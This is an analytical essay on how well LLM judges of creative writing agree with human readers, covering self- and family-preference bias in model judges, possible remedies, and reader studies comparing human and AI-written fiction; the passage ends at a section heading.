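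In one example of the disagreement, a user asked for a short story about moving from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. Kimi K2, which then ranked second on EQ-Bench, and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote one. Several professionals read both stories, and all preferred Gemini's. Kimi's began by comparing time to "a hound circling a tree, nose to bark, tail to the past". One professional counted four metaphors in its first five sentences and complained that the story ended years after college.

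EQ-Bench's judge preferred Kimi K2's story to Gemini's on seven of nine criteria, with 28 plus signs to Gemini's 3. Gemini won on avoiding verbosity and avoiding poetic overload, the two criteria that matched the professionals' complaint, but the other seven outweighed them. The judge gave Kimi K2 four plus signs each for writing quality and avoiding clichés.

In another example, a clearly upset mother asked for help with a text message to her partner. The professional preferred a clear, firm message from GPT-5.2 Chat. EQ-Bench's judge preferred a longer, more formal one and praised its "clear organization, transitions, and varied sentence structure", which hardly matter in a text message. Surge AI chose these examples to support its case, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen.

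Paech does not seem to have published a reply, but had already warned that the judge may favour slop. Paech has also tested judges with EQ-Bench's *Judgemark*. A 2024 version had each judge mark stories from 19 models on 36 criteria, and assessed the judge partly by how well its results correlated with the models' standing on Arena. A judge can do well on that measure and still be wrong about many individual stories.

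### Wrong about stories, right about rankings

Item agreement is how often a judge and readers choose the same text, while ranking agreement is how closely their orderings of the models match after all the verdicts are combined. Ranking agreement can be high even when item agreement is low, because random errors in the verdicts tend to cancel out.

Suppose readers prefer model A's story to model B's in 60% of pairs, and a judge agrees with them on 65% of pairs, whichever model they preferred. The judge will choose A's story this often:

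0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.53

The judge is wrong about more than a third of the pairs but still favors A overall. It takes about 1,100 pairs to clearly distinguish A's 53% win rate from a tie. If the judge agreed with readers on only 54% of pairs, about the average for untrained judges on WritingPreferenceBench, A would win 50.8% of the verdicts, and it would take about 15,000 pairs to distinguish that from a tie.

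Errors that favour one model don't cancel out. Suppose readers prefer model A's story to model B's in 60% of pairs, but B uses many metaphors and the judge favours them. The judge agrees with readers on 95% of the pairs in which they prefer B, but on only 45% of those in which they prefer A. Its overall agreement is still 65% (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.95), but it chooses A's story in only 29% of pairs (0.60 × 0.45 + 0.40 × 0.05), so it ranks B first. Kimi K2 may be a real example. It was second on EQ-Bench when Surge AI criticised the benchmark, but 33rd of 35 on Surge AI's list in August 2026. Newer models account for some of that difference, but Kimi K2 also ranked below several models of about its own age.

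In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Kargi and Salinas (2026) used Arena's data to measure how well model judges agree with human voters on individual pairs of answers and on overall rankings. Eight judges each scored about 25,000 pairs of answers from 55 models. Their kappas with the human voters were only 0.15 to 0.23, partly because of ties. When the judge and the voter both chose a winner, they chose the same one 72% to 78% of the time. Yet the rankings based on the judges' verdicts correlated at 0.87 to 0.98 with the ranking based on human votes.

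The judges ranked the models in nearly the same order as human voters did, but misjudged the gaps between them. Their ratings differed from the human ratings by 45.9 points on average, mainly because they rated strong models too high and weak models too low. This can happen when a judge is more consistent than voters are. If voters choose the stronger model 64% of the time because their tastes vary, that model has a 100-point lead. A judge that applies one standard to every answer might choose it 80% of the time, which implies a lead of about 241 points.

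Kargi and Salinas fixed most of this by using how strongly the judge preferred an answer. The judge marked both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and *s* was the average difference between their marks. The usual method counts any lead as a full win. They instead converted the lead into a probability:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β*s*))

The parameter β, which controls how much a lead in marks raises the probability of winning, was fitted to human votes, excluding all votes on the model being rated. For most judges β was near 0.5, which makes a half-point lead a 56% chance of winning and a four-point lead an 88% chance. Human votes support treating small and large leads differently, because judges agreed with voters 53% of the time when their two marks were nearly equal and 85% when the marks differed by more than four points.

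Using these probabilities in the Bradley–Terry formula cut the average error from 45.9 points to 17.9 and barely changed the order of the models. A developer could therefore estimate a new model's Arena rating fairly well without collecting human votes on that model.

The method is less useful for choosing the best writer. Its prompts covered everything people ask on Arena, and the judges' errors on stories may be larger or may favour particular styles. The 55 models also differed widely in ability, which makes them easier to rank. Even for the most precise judge, the 90% prediction interval for a new model's human rating was about 74 points wide, wider than the 43-point gap between first and fifteenth place in Arena's creative-writing ranking.

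## Do model judges favour writing from their own family?

If a model judge favours stories by its own developer's models, collecting more verdicts won't correct the ranking, because the errors are all in the same direction. EQ-Bench, for example, uses a Claude model to rank Claude models against other developers' models.

A model judge shows self-preference when it rates its own outputs higher than their quality deserves, and family preference when it does the same for outputs of other models from the same developer or series. A judge may also prefer machine text to human text, whichever model wrote it. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4 judges four equally good ghost stories, written by itself, Claude Opus 4, a Gemini model and a person. Self-preference would raise the mark of its own story, and family preference would raise the mark of the Opus story. A general preference for machine text would raise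 the marks of all three machine stories equally, which would leave a ranking of models unchanged but distort any comparison with human writers.

### Recognising its own summaries

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) examines whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. The researchers had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles. They then showed each model one of its own summaries alongside one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the models tended to favour their own summaries.

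Some of that favour was deserved. Twenty people with humanities degrees compared the machine summaries and preferred GPT-4's to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time. But GPT-4 favoured its own summaries by a much wider margin than these readers did.

The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. After 500 examples, both were right more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relation was roughly linear. Models trained on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same relation.

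Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes the preference, although they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove it. Both questions asked for a choice between the same two summaries, so a model that has learned to answer "which did you write?" with its own summary may do the same out of habit when asked "which is better?".

### When a strong model is right

A judge may usually pick its own family's writing because that family writes best. A judge from a weak family may seem impartial because it picks its own family's writing only half the time, even though an impartial judge would pick it less often.

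*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated the two possibilities for four model families (Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, Meta's Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma 2 and 01.AI's Yi 1.5). Each family answered 194 prompts, and a judge from each family compared all six pairings of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge read its own text, so the experiment measures family preference, not self-preference. The prompts came from general chat tests and were not limited to creative writing.

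A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If a judge picked different winners in the two orders, each answer got 0.5. The average of these results is the judge's support for a family:

| Family | Support from its own judge | Same judge's support for the other families | Gap between candidates | Support from the other judges | Gap between judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.460 | +0.160 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
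| Llama | 0.542 | 0.486 | +0.056 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.486 | +0.057 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.501 | −0.004 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

The gap between candidates compares the support that one judge gives to different families. By that measure Qwen's judge looks strongly biased and Yi's looks perfectly fair. But the other three judges also thought well of Qwen's answers and poorly of Yi's. The gap between judges holds the candidate fixed and asks whether its own family's judge supports it more than the others do. By that measure, Qwen and Yi have the same bias of 0.076. (Llama's last figure differs by 0.001 from a subtraction of the rounded numbers.)

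The two measures are related by simple algebra. Let *s* be how far a family's average support from all four judges lies above 0.5, and let *f* be the further support that it gets from its own judge. Then

gap between candidates = (4/3) × (*s* + *f*)

gap between judges = (4/3) × *f*

The factor of 4/3 appears because the four figures in each comparison have a fixed average, so when one is above it, the mean of the other three must be a third as far below it. For Qwen, the strength of its answers contributes 0.084 and family preference contributes 0.076, for a total of 0.160. For Yi, weak answers contribute −0.080, which almost exactly cancels the same family preference.

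Across the four families, a candidate's support averaged 55.1% from its own family's judge and 48.3% from the others. The difference is 6.7 percentage points before rounding, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. That would equal about 47 points on Arena's scale, slightly more than the gap between first and fifteenth place in its creative-writing ranking. A benchmark with a single model judge could therefore easily rank closely matched writers in the wrong order.

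Awuni and colleagues also checked whether the favoured answers were better in ways the judges' verdicts didn't capture. Two people compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. When the researchers added the choices both people agreed on to the analysis, the family effect barely changed. The two people agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.48), so the comparison could have missed small differences in quality.

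The 6.7 points may understate the preference of a judge whose verdicts are consistent. The judges changed their verdicts on 55.4% of pairs when the order changed, and such pairs add nothing to the measured preference. On the remaining pairs, the lift was 21.1 points. This is not a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected set, and more of them came from the Qwen judge, which was more consistent than the Gemma judge.

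#### Using human marks as the standard

Another way to allow for quality is to compare each judge's marks with people's. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected 5,364 answers from nine models and had three trained people mark each one on qualities such as helpfulness, completeness and conciseness. The nine models then marked the same answers. The researchers fitted this formula, with a further adjustment for the quality being marked:

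judge's mark = judge's leniency + slope × human mark + self bonus + family bonus

The leniency term keeps a judge from looking biased just because it gives everyone high marks. The slope allows for judges that respond more or less strongly than people to differences in quality. In the paper's illustration, the slope is 0.8 and the self bonus is 0.25, so if people mark an answer 0.5, the judge would give it 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it itself.

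GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, and the GPT and Claude judges also overrated other models in their families. The Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The biases were small but could affect close comparisons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o differed by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly the amount by which they overrated themselves.

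The study provides less evidence about creative writing, because Spiliopoulou and colleagues left out requests they considered overly subjective, such as "Tell me a joke". Their method also assumes that, apart from any self-preference, judges score length and style the way people do. If a judge rates ornate prose higher than people do and also writes it, the formula will count that difference as self-preference. In fiction, where tastes in style differ widely, a preference for a style would be hard to separate from self-preference.

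### Why judges might prefer familiar text

A judge can't recognise a story by another model in its family as its own, so self-recognition alone doesn't explain family preference. A broader explanation, the familiarity account, is that judges favour predictable text, meaning text whose tokens they assign high probability given the tokens before them. Models from one family usually share training data and methods, so each tends to assign high probability to the others' wording.

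Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge by having the judge calculate the probability of the answer's first 400 characters. The typical token had a probability of about 50% when a model from the judge's own family had written the answer, and about 25% when a model from another family had. When they added predictability to an analysis that already controlled for quality, style and length, the preference for the judge's own family fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds. On Arena's scale, it fell from about 52 points to about 20.

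This fits the familiarity account, but it doesn't show that predictability caused 61% of the preference. Shared training could make text from the same family both easier to predict and closer to the kind of answer the judge prefers. Predictable text may also be better in some respects, since a clear sentence is often easier to predict than a muddled one. To test whether predictability causes the preference, an experiment would have to change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same, and nobody did that here.

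A preference for predictable text would be especially harmful when judging stories. Suppose a family of models often opens ghost stories with the smell of rain on old stone. A judge from that family would assign the opening a high probability and might score it higher as a result, while a reader who has seen it 20 times would call it a cliché. The judge would then reward the clichés its family produces most. This prediction is untested, because the study covered general prompts and didn't measure clichés.

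### How much of the bias is real?

A judge can pick its own bad answer without favouring itself. A model that can't answer a question correctly may also be unable to judge answers to it, so it may guess between a right answer and its own wrong one. It would then choose its own answer half the time.

In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated self-preference from poor judgement by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge picks the replacement just as often, it is judging the question poorly rather than favouring itself. On a multiple-choice exam, Qwen 2.5 72B favoured its own wrong answers 62.0% of the time and other models' 42.7%, an excess of 19.3 points. Llama 3.1 8B favoured its own 35.5% of the time and others' 35.2%, so almost all of its apparent self-preference was error.

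Applying this baseline to the methods of four earlier studies left only 51% of the findings statistically significant and removed, on average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

More of the excess remained on open-ended instructions, which are closer to requests for writing, and it grew with the size of the Qwen model. It was about zero for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 4.9 points for 7 billion, 9.2 for 14 billion and 11.9 for 32 billion. For Gemma 2 9B, it was 22.9 points. Other language models decided which answers were worse, so their mistakes could affect these figures.

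When Roytburg and colleagues reran the news-summary tests, they found no excess self-preference in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. On one set of articles, GPT-4 favoured its own inferior summaries 49.2% of the time and other models' inferior summaries about 67%. The check isn't fully independent, because the summaries were classed as inferior by GPT-5, which comes from the same developer as both judges. The rerun didn't repeat the training experiment or settle whether stronger recognition can increase the preference.

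#### Recent judges

Self-preference still appears in much newer models. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. All eight favoured their own answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did.

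In a ranking of eight, moving up one place means beating one more of seven rivals, so the 1.22 places equal about 17 percentage points of head-to-head wins. In longer simulated conversations between doctors and patients, the effect was 0.53 to 0.62 places, or about 8 or 9 points. The comparison group for each answer included another model from the same family. If that model also favoured the answer, these figures slightly understate self-preference.

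These results don't contradict the finding that most measured self-preference vanished, because the studies make different comparisons. Suppose a judge scores confident prose highly, and both it and a rival model write confidently. It may overrate its own weak answer and the rival's equally, so the baseline of Roytburg and colleagues would show no self-preference. Judges that mark confident prose down would rank the first judge's answer lower than it does, so the method of Ansari and colleagues would show a bias. That bias still matters for a benchmark, because the choice of judge would change the model's rank.

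The example also shows how hard it is to define bias in fiction. A model may write spare prose and reward it in others because it applies the same standard to both, as human writers do. Without ground truth for quality, researchers can show that a judge disagrees with other judges or with readers, but they can't always show that it is wrong.

#### Judges that mark themselves down

Some judges seem to disfavour their own work. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had given nearly equal marks. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted a baseline, the rate at which the judge chose a preselected answer both times when two other models had written the pair.

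Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own only 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, favoured itself in *Play Favorites*, which suggests that a model's developer does not reliably predict the direction of its bias.

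The paper says its baseline removes a judge's general taste in style, but it can't do so fully. A taste for bullet points cancels out in the baseline, where either answer in a pair can be the preselected one, but not when the judge compares its own bulleted answers with plainer ones. A score near zero can also mislead. Llama 3.2 3B chose its own answer in both orders only 0.7% of the time because it almost never gave a consistent verdict.

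About a third of the tasks involved generating text, but the results don't show whether the bias is worse for writing. The paper gives two inconsistent breakdowns by task: Qwen3 Thinking's bias on text-generation tasks is 86 points in one and 33.6 in the other.

*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth, 2026) offers a closer test for creative work. Large Gemma, Llama and Qwen models compared feedback on stories, much of it written by smaller models from the same families. Like Awuni and colleagues, the researchers compared how different judges rated the same writer. The Gemma judge gave the smaller Gemma model a win rate 3.8 points higher than the other judges did. The Llama judge favoured the smaller Llama model by 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge rated the smaller Qwen model 2.8 points lower than the other judges did.

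Both experiments used the same three series of models, yet Qwen's preference changed from +7.6 points on general prompts to −2.8 on story feedback. The change of task may explain this, or it may be that Stahl and colleagues had specially trained some of the small models to give better feedback, which may have made their text less familiar to judges from the same family. The paper gives no margins of error for these differences, and the −2.8 figure is for feedback on stories rather than stories themselves.

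Model judges do not always favour their own family. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026), judges marked answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Two of the answering models came from the same families as some of the judges. After an adjustment for human marks, those judges rated their own family's models about the same as the other judges did. The largest difference was 0.035 standard deviations, far too small to matter, but two families are too few to support a general rule.

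These experiments make it likely that many judges favour their own text or that of related models, but not that all do. The size of the effect varies with the judge, the task and the method. None of the experiments provides direct evidence on stories or poems.

### Machine text and human text

A preference for machine text over human text is harder to measure because it requires a fair assessment of the human text's quality. Panickssery and colleagues found that all three of their models showed the strongest self-preference when the alternative was a human summary. But their human readers compared the machine summaries only with one another, so the models may have been right that the human summaries were worse.

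In *AI–AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) had language models choose between pairs of consumer products, academic papers or films. In each pair, a person had described one option and a language model the other. The models tended to choose the one described by a language model. They were choosing between the items, not judging the prose, but this kind of bias could affect any model that reads competing proposals or advertisements.

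Such choices may depend on length and wording rather than authorship. Ansari and colleagues cite work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which judges preferred machine-written medical answers to human ones. The preference depended more on length and wording than on whether the judge could tell who had written the answer. Long answers scored well even when the researchers paired them with unrelated questions. A judge that prefers long answers, regardless of who wrote them, will favour machine text whenever models write more than people do.

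The evidence on stories points the same way but is mixed. Tutone and colleagues' model judge gave machine stories perfect marks for creativity, but readers did not. The judges Xia and colleagues tested did worse when a person had written the preferred story. Neither result shows whether the judges responded to authorship, polish or some other feature that machine stories tend to share.

Self-preference can also be hard to tell apart from a general preference for machine text. If a model rates its own report above a better one by a person, the cause may be either bias or both. To separate them, the same judge would need to compare the human report with one by an unrelated model.

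### Which remedies work?

Hiding the writers' names is the simplest precaution, but it does little to reduce self-preference. The eight judges in the medical test favoured themselves even though they saw no names. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names on 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, by 0.094 places, so the cues must lie mostly in the text. Names can still sway some judges. On one set of news articles, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on the summaries, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name. Hiding names is still worthwhile because it is easy to do.

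Researchers could also disguise which model wrote a text by having another model paraphrase it. That may be acceptable for a factual answer, whose content can stay the same when the wording changes. But in a story or poem, the wording is much of what the judge should assess, and the paraphrasing model would add elements of its own style.

Excluding judges from the competitors' families removes family preference more directly. In a contest between Qwen and Yi, only the Llama and Gemma judges would vote. This works best when many developers make good judges. If only three do, a contest between two of them leaves only the third's judges, and their particular tastes decide the result. Different contests would also have different judges, which can produce circular results (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) that reflect differences between the judges more than between the writers.

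A model's closest relatives may also come from other developers. Models can learn from text produced by another company's model, and may then write and judge like it. When Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges' marks, the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different developers.

#### Mixed panels

A mixed panel keeps all the judges and averages their verdicts, so each family's preference counts for less. With one judge from each of four families, only one of the four votes gives a candidate extra favour. Such a panel would shrink Gemma's advantage in the experiment by Awuni and colleagues from 8.4 points to about 2.1, and Llama's from 3.4 to about 0.9. When Gemma and Llama are compared with each other, these advantages partly cancel.

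A balanced panel evens out favouritism only among families that have a judge on it. A competitor from a fifth family would get no extra favour, while its rivals would. When one judge shared a family with one of the candidates, the winner differed from the balanced panel's choice in 18.5% of comparisons. Removing one family from a balanced panel changed the winner in 2.2% to 13.4% of comparisons.

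A panel also can't correct a taste that all its members share. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on Indian-language answers that three people had marked, using the average of two people's marks as the standard. On whether an answer read as acceptable language, one model's marks correlated at about 0.25 with that standard. Averaging five models' marks raised the correlation to 0.38, and the researchers estimate that an unlimited number of similar models would raise it only to about 0.40, below the 0.43 that the third person reached.

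Two models were enough to match the third person on the easier-to-check question of whether the answer met the task's requirements. Judging literary taste is probably more like judging whether language is acceptable, so a panel's close agreement about a story is weak evidence that readers will agree with the panel. Panels can still reduce noise. In the story-feedback test, the majority vote of three judges correlated at 0.38 with people's ratings, compared with 0.34 to 0.36 for the individual judges.

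#### Correcting the marks

Spiliopoulou and colleagues propose estimating each judge's self bonus and family bonus and subtracting them from its marks. This requires human marks on a sample of the texts. The sample should be the same kind of writing as the texts being judged, because the bonuses varied with the quality being marked and the type of task. A correction estimated on factual answers could easily be wrong for stories, and might have the wrong sign, as Qwen's reversal suggests.

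Changing the judge's instructions can help too. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. LongCat would still favour itself by 21 points if its 30.7-point bias fell by that much. A fiction benchmark would need different criteria, since accuracy and logic have little to do with whether a ghost story is frightening.

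A benchmark can publish its ranking with and without each family of judges. If a model leads only when judges from its own family are included, readers can discount the lead. This check can't detect a preference for machine prose that all the judges share, because the remaining judges would still have it. Detecting that requires people to compare human and machine texts without knowing the source of each.

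## Do ordinary and expert readers prefer the same writing?

A model judge's preference for machine prose matters less if people share it. A blinded comparison, where readers don't know who or what wrote each text, can show whether they do. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, ran one with two groups of readers. The experts were 28 US-based writers, all but one of whom had completed or were taking a Master of Fine Arts in writing. The lay readers were 131 college-educated people from the United States and Britain.

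The experts also wrote the human texts. Each task called for a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Alice Munro or Haruki Murakami. The writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the style and a description of what should happen in the passage. Three writers imitated each author, with no time limit, for a total of 150 passages. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each imitated every author once from the same prompt, for another 150.

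In a second round, Chakrabarty and Dhillon fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a chosen set of texts. They bought the e-books of 30 living authors, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o describe the content of each. They then trained GPT-4o to turn the descriptions back into the author's passages, leaving out the passage it would later have to imitate. This gave 90 more pairs of human and machine text.

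Three experts and five lay readers compared each pair, and the majority decided which text was better written. Judges also saw the original author's passage and decided which imitation was closer to it. No expert judged their own work.

| Human text preferred, as a share of pairs | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models: writing quality | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Prompted models: closeness to the author's style | 72.0% | 52.7% |
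| Fine-tuned model: writing quality | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Fine-tuned model: closeness to the author's style | 18.9% | 20.0% |

Lay and expert readers disagreed sharply about the prompted models but hardly at all about the fine-tuned one. Lay readers may have had no overall preference when judging the prompted models, since the margin of error on the 44% is about eight points with 150 pairs. The abstract's claim that they consistently preferred machine writing is therefore too strong for those models.

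A majority vote also exaggerates the preferences of individual readers. If each expert independently chose the human text 73% of the time, most experts in a group of three would choose it 82% of the time.

### What fine-tuning changed

Fine-tuning shifted experts' judgments of quality by 45 percentage points and lay readers' by 13. The two rounds also used different authors and models, but neither difference alone can explain the experts' shift. Experts chose the machine text in 26 of the 150 prompted pairs. Even if all 26 involved the 30 authors used later, machine text would have won 29% of those authors' 90 pairs, compared with 62% after fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote 50 of the prompted passages, so even if all 26 wins were its own, it would have won 52% of its pairs, still below 62%.

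Whether experts now prefer the machine text is less certain. They chose it in 62% of 90 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points, so the result only just excludes an even split. The fine-tuned model also had the advantage of training on an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 excerpts and whatever they had already read. That advantage probably mattered most for style, where both groups chose the machine text about 80% of the time.

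Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrasing and ornament that experts had used to recognise machine prose. The experts may also have shown a human version of family preference, since they were judging prose by people from the same kind of writing programme as their own. An editor of crime novels might have liked less of it. The reversal fits this explanation too, because fine-tuning taught the model to write like authors these programmes admire, including Sally Rooney and Kazuo Ishiguro.

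All three models date from 2024, so the experts' 82.7% is weak evidence of how they would judge a current model without fine-tuning. Professional writers judge newer models for Surge AI's Hemingway-bench, but they compare these models only with one another.

### What the two groups look for

Every judge had to explain each choice and point to particular lines. Lay readers mostly praised writing that flowed well or was easy to follow. Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for lay readers, and more often discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and the purpose of an image.

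In one pair, a character called Kant comes out to his family, friends and coworkers in a defensive mass email. An expert preferred the version full of internet slang because its conversational voice conveyed Kant's humour and self-deprecation. A lay reader also noticed the voice but preferred the other version, because the slangy one was "hard to grasp at first" and needed a second reading.

Expert and lay readers sometimes preferred the same passage. When judging imitations of the novelist Marilynne Robinson, an expert and a lay reader both chose the fine-tuned model's passage. The expert liked the rhythm of a sentence that begins "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking", and the lay reader thought a line about a wild berry was beautiful.

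The experts also agreed with one another much more than the lay readers did, with kappas on writing quality of 0.41 to 0.67, compared with 0.07 to 0.22. Given such low agreement, many lay readers may have had firm but opposite preferences, and others may have chosen almost at random, so their near-even split on prompted models doesn't mean that they found the two kinds of text equally good.

### Whole stories from ChatGPT

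In a study published in *Judgment and Decision Making* in August 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University tested complete short stories, pairing each of three human stories from literary magazines and anthologies with a ChatGPT story on the same theme. In the first experiment, 1,682 adults each read one of the six stories, which was labeled, sometimes falsely, as written by a person or an AI. They rated the story's quality and completed the Story World Absorption Scale, a questionnaire about how deeply a story draws the reader in.

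Readers rated the ChatGPT stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement, according to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026). Stories labelled as human also scored higher than stories labelled as AI, whoever had written them. Labelling the ChatGPT stories as human raised their scores by about 3%.

Suppose that a human story labelled as AI scores 100 for quality and that the two effects multiply. With true labels, the human story would score 103 and the ChatGPT story 106. The ChatGPT story would score about 109 if it were labelled as human. Readers did give their highest ratings to machine stories that they believed a person had written, but on these figures they would rate machine stories above human ones even if every label were true.

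The number of readers makes the averages for these six stories fairly precise, but three pairs are a tiny sample of fiction. If ChatGPT wrote the better story in half of all such pairs, it would still win all three pairs in a random sample one time in eight. The researchers attribute the result to ease of reading, since ChatGPT's stories tend to be more direct and have clearer themes. That matches the reasons Chakrabarty and Dhillon's lay readers gave, but the ratings alone can't confirm this explanation.

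Other tests with whole stories have had mixed results. The University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which readers found ChatGPT's stories less engaging than human ones. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2025) posted four very short stories by ChatGPT and four by established authors, including himself and Robin Hobb. ChatGPT's stories scored higher on average, and one of them took first place. Lawrence says the test wasn't rigorous, but it drew 964 voters, according to PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories*. One of the participating authors also took the test, and both of that author's favourites were by ChatGPT.

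#### Telling the sources apart

Sears and Weisberg ran two more experiments in which each participant read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and tried to pick out the human one. *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) reports that the 424 people in one experiment were right 39.93% of the time and the 481 in the other were right 51.97% of the time. The three experiments had 2,587 participants in total. Some news accounts give lower totals because they omit some participants.

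The 52% is compatible with guessing, but the 40% is too low to be chance. Participants in that experiment must have noticed some difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. Familiarity with fiction didn't help, but experience with AI systems did, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

Prize judges have the same difficulty. In 2026, readers online alleged that AI had written three of the five winning entries in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, and results from a detection tool supported the allegations. Digital Trends reports that a separate check by the prize's publisher was inconclusive. Detection tools make mistakes, so the allegations remain unproven. Even proof that a model wrote a winning story wouldn't show that the story was bad.

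### What a label does

The Villanova experiment found that labels had a fairly small effect. A larger project included 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, according to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*. Telling readers that AI had written a text lowered their evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried poems and prose, first-person and third-person narrators, and human and alien characters, but none reliably reduced the penalty.

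Model judges seem to react to authorship labels more strongly than people do. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that people favoured text labelled as human-written by 13.7 percentage points and language models by 34.3. Evaluators also praised a feature when they thought a person had written the text but criticised the same feature when they thought a machine had.

Il Foglio calls the preference for a human author an aesthetic prejudice. That seems fair when readers are judging only the prose, because labeling a passage as human or AI doesn't change its words. But a reader may also value a story as one person's attempt to tell others something, and then it matters who wrote it, much as it matters to a reader of a memoir whether the events happened.

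What people say about authorship may not match what they do. Abel, of Bowdoin College, gave 654 people a story labelled as human or AI and asked how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their ratings of the story. It didn't change how long they spent reading or how much money and work they offered, even among the 36% who said they valued human writing more.

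### The *New York Times* quiz

In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that asked readers to choose one short passage from each of five pairs. One passage in each pair came from a well-known work, such as Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* or Hilary Mantel's *Wolf Hall*. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the other after being shown the original and told to write its own version in its own voice. The least popular human passage, by the astronomer Carl Sagan, won 35% of the votes.

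The comparison was unequal. Claude could borrow each passage's idea and wrote its version to be read alone, whereas the human authors had written theirs as part of a longer work. Some participants also recognised the famous passages, so the test wasn't blind for them. Chakrabarty and Dhillon avoided this problem by having judges compare machine text with new human imitations instead of the original author's words.

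#### Are readers choosing the better text or the human one?

The journalist Max Read, in *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, argues that when a quiz asks which passage reads better, people guess which one is human and then prefer that one, so the quiz may not measure preference at all. He draws on findings that people prefer text they believe is human and are often worse than chance at recognising human writing. In Brian Porter and Edouard Machery's 2024 experiment on poems, which Read cites, participants identified the source correctly 46.6% of the time. Read thinks people choose the smoother passage because they wrongly take smoothness as a sign of a human author.

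The Villanova results suggest that this isn't the full explanation. Sears and Weisberg labeled each story with its supposed author, so readers had no need to guess, and the ChatGPT stories still scored higher. Some readers may have doubted the labels, but the labels clearly influenced the ratings.

Wrong guesses about authorship also seem too weak to produce large majorities. Suppose 60% of readers take the machine passage for the human one, 40% get it right, and each guess shifts a reader's choice 13.7 points toward the passage they think is human. The effects mostly cancel, and the machine passage gains less than three points (0.6 × 13.7 − 0.4 × 13.7). Even if every reader had mistaken Claude's passage for Sagan's, the gain would be 13.7 points, less than the 15 points by which Sagan's passage fell short of an even split. This calculation is rough because the figures come from different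 experiments. A guess about the author could also count for more when a reader likes neither passage.

Read's account makes a testable prediction. If people choose whatever sounds human to them, they should start to prefer clumsier or stranger prose once they associate smoothness with machines. If they instead like clear writing, their choices should stay much the same as they get better at spotting machine text.

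#### The case for the human passages

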